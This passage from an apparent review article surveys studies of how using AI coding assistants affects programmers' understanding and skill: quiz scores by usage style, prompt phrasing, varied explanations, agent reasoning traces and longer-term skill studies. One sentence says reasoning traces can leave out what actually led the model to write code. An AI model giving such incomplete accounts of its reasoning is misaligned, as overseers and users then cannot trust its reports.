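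Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked with it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
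| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find or fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny. The participants also chose their own approach, and better programmers may prefer to ask about concepts. Shen and Tamkin don't claim that the way of asking caused the scores.

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. So even on a favourable reading, good questions mostly prevented a loss of learning. The 86% figure, which would suggest a gain, comes from only two people.

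The top three groups all worked with the answers, either by writing the code themselves or by going back over what the assistant had written. Asking for explanations can't explain the difference between the groups, because 21 of the 25 users whose recordings were available did so at least once. The people who kept asking for help with errors asked more questions than most and scored lowest.

### When asking didn't help

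Balepur and colleagues also looked at how their agent's users phrased their prompts. Nine users who worded at least some requests in terms of the code, such as by naming the page element to change, averaged 74% on the comprehension questions. Six who had asked the agent to explain the codebase averaged 64%, the lowest of four overlapping groups, even though they had done as well as anyone on an earlier web programming quiz.

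The questions were probably different from those in Anthropic's trial, which this result seems to contradict. Requests for explanations made up fewer than 5% of the prompts, so most of the six people can't have asked more than once or twice, and the paper's example, "First, explain the whole project", is broad. A general overview at the start is unlikely to help much with later questions about particular functions. With so few people, the low average could also be due to chance.

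Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, followed ten experienced developers more closely. The developers had up to two and a quarter hours to add a series of features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines, using GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers coded every prompt and screen recording, counted how many of 136 tests each developer's code passed, and asked the developers to explain how they had worked and how their solution worked. For each task, a rubric awarded up to three points for explaining the process and four for explaining the solution, for a maximum of 14 points over the first two tasks. Three language models marked the answers against the code each developer had submitted.

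Eight of the ten developers were in the top half for both test results and explanations, or in the bottom half for both. Of the other two, one passed only 31 tests but scored 10 points for understanding. The other passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, and told the researchers, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Yet about a quarter of this developer's prompts had asked the agent to inspect or explain something, and almost 30% had asked it to check its work.

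The five developers with the best explanations asked the agent to check its work less often than the rest, in 15.2% of prompts compared with 21.9%. They also spent a larger share of the session, by 16 percentage points, watching it search, edit and run commands. But they hardly ever opened the source files themselves, which somewhat conflicts with the idea that understanding comes from reading code. Watching an agent's edits as they appear may give developers some of the understanding they would get from reading the files, though a screen recording can't show whether they were paying attention.

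Ten people are too few to establish any of these patterns, and Qiao and colleagues present them only as a description of this sample.

### What the explanation itself contributes

The content of an explanation could matter, as well as how the reader uses it. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (Bernstein, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 971 first-year engineering students in autumn 2024. Each student saw two short C programs, each with three explanations by GPT-4o. For each program, some students got three answers to the same general prompt, while others got one explanation of what the code does, one of the concept behind it, and one of its goal.

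Students answered open questions correctly more often with the varied explanations than with the general ones on all three programs in the study, by about eight percentage points each time. For a program that adds up a list of numbers, 47.9% of answers were correct with varied explanations and 40.2% with general ones. The overall effect wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.095). Multiple-choice results didn't differ significantly, and students rated the two kinds of explanation about equally helpful.

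The type of question made a much bigger difference. Almost nine in ten students chose the right multiple-choice answer about the adding program, but fewer than half answered correctly when they had to explain in their own words how its method compared with a loop. The open question may have been harder in other ways, but a programmer who accepts a correct description of `mean_active` could also be unable to explain the function themselves.

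All the students received explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations help at all. They also read fixed texts, whereas a programmer can ask the assistant about whatever is still unclear.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Some agents show their reasoning trace, so the programmer gets an explanation without asking. *Useful but Unwieldy* (Catalan, Dizon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 36 software engineers and students about these traces and interviewed four of them. Each person read a sample exchange with the coding agent Cline.

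Respondents valued the traces for checking an agent's work, but many found them too long, repetitive or full of unfamiliar terms. One said that the agent seemed to be "talking to itself". Another, who manages software infrastructure, had started asking for explanations from the point of view of someone in that job. Only 19.4% would have liked diagrams in place of the prose in a trace, and 8.3% in place of the code.

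Some respondents read the trace only when something had visibly gone wrong. This is a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't catch wrong answers that look right. Programmers who do this also read least about the code that works, which they may have to change later.

The survey collected opinions from a small sample and didn't test whether reading a trace improved anyone's understanding. Even a programmer who reads the whole trace may learn only a justification for the code, since traces can leave out what led the model to write it.

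### What separates the good results from the bad

The clearest difference is how much of the work the person still does, and it also appears in larger experiments, mostly outside programming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered scores by about 0.42 standard deviations when participants later worked without it. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

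The same review describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, which found that access to an assistant *raised* later test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains came mainly from people who had asked it to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports what appears to be the same experiment, and adds that students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Excluding the rule-breakers reduces the benefit to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them. A smaller gain remained a week later.

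So AI help doesn't always reduce learning, and asking about concepts is the most promising way to use it. But researchers didn't randomly assign people to a way of asking in any of these comparisons. An experiment that randomly assigned some people to ask about concepts and others to ask for solutions would provide much stronger evidence.

Results also depend on what using AI is compared with. Anthropic's trial and the study by Balepur and colleagues compare it with writing most or all of the code yourself, which is a demanding standard. For someone who inherits a codebase, the alternative to asking is reading the code without help, and none of the programming experiments above tests that comparison directly. The Rostock result is mildly encouraging, because even building code through a chat left people far better prepared than receiving code they had no part in building.

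Most of the tests took place within a couple of hours, so they provide little evidence about lasting skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to the teams of two major contests. The site doesn't monitor AI use, and users may have turned to AI because they were improving slowly, so the study can't establish that AI slowed their improvement.

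A programmer who needs `mean_active` only once can simply use the checked answer. One who will have to maintain it can test their understanding with little effort by closing the chat, explaining why the four users give 15, and writing `median_active` so that it treats suspended users the same way. If they get stuck, a question about that point is a much better next question than "Explain this module".
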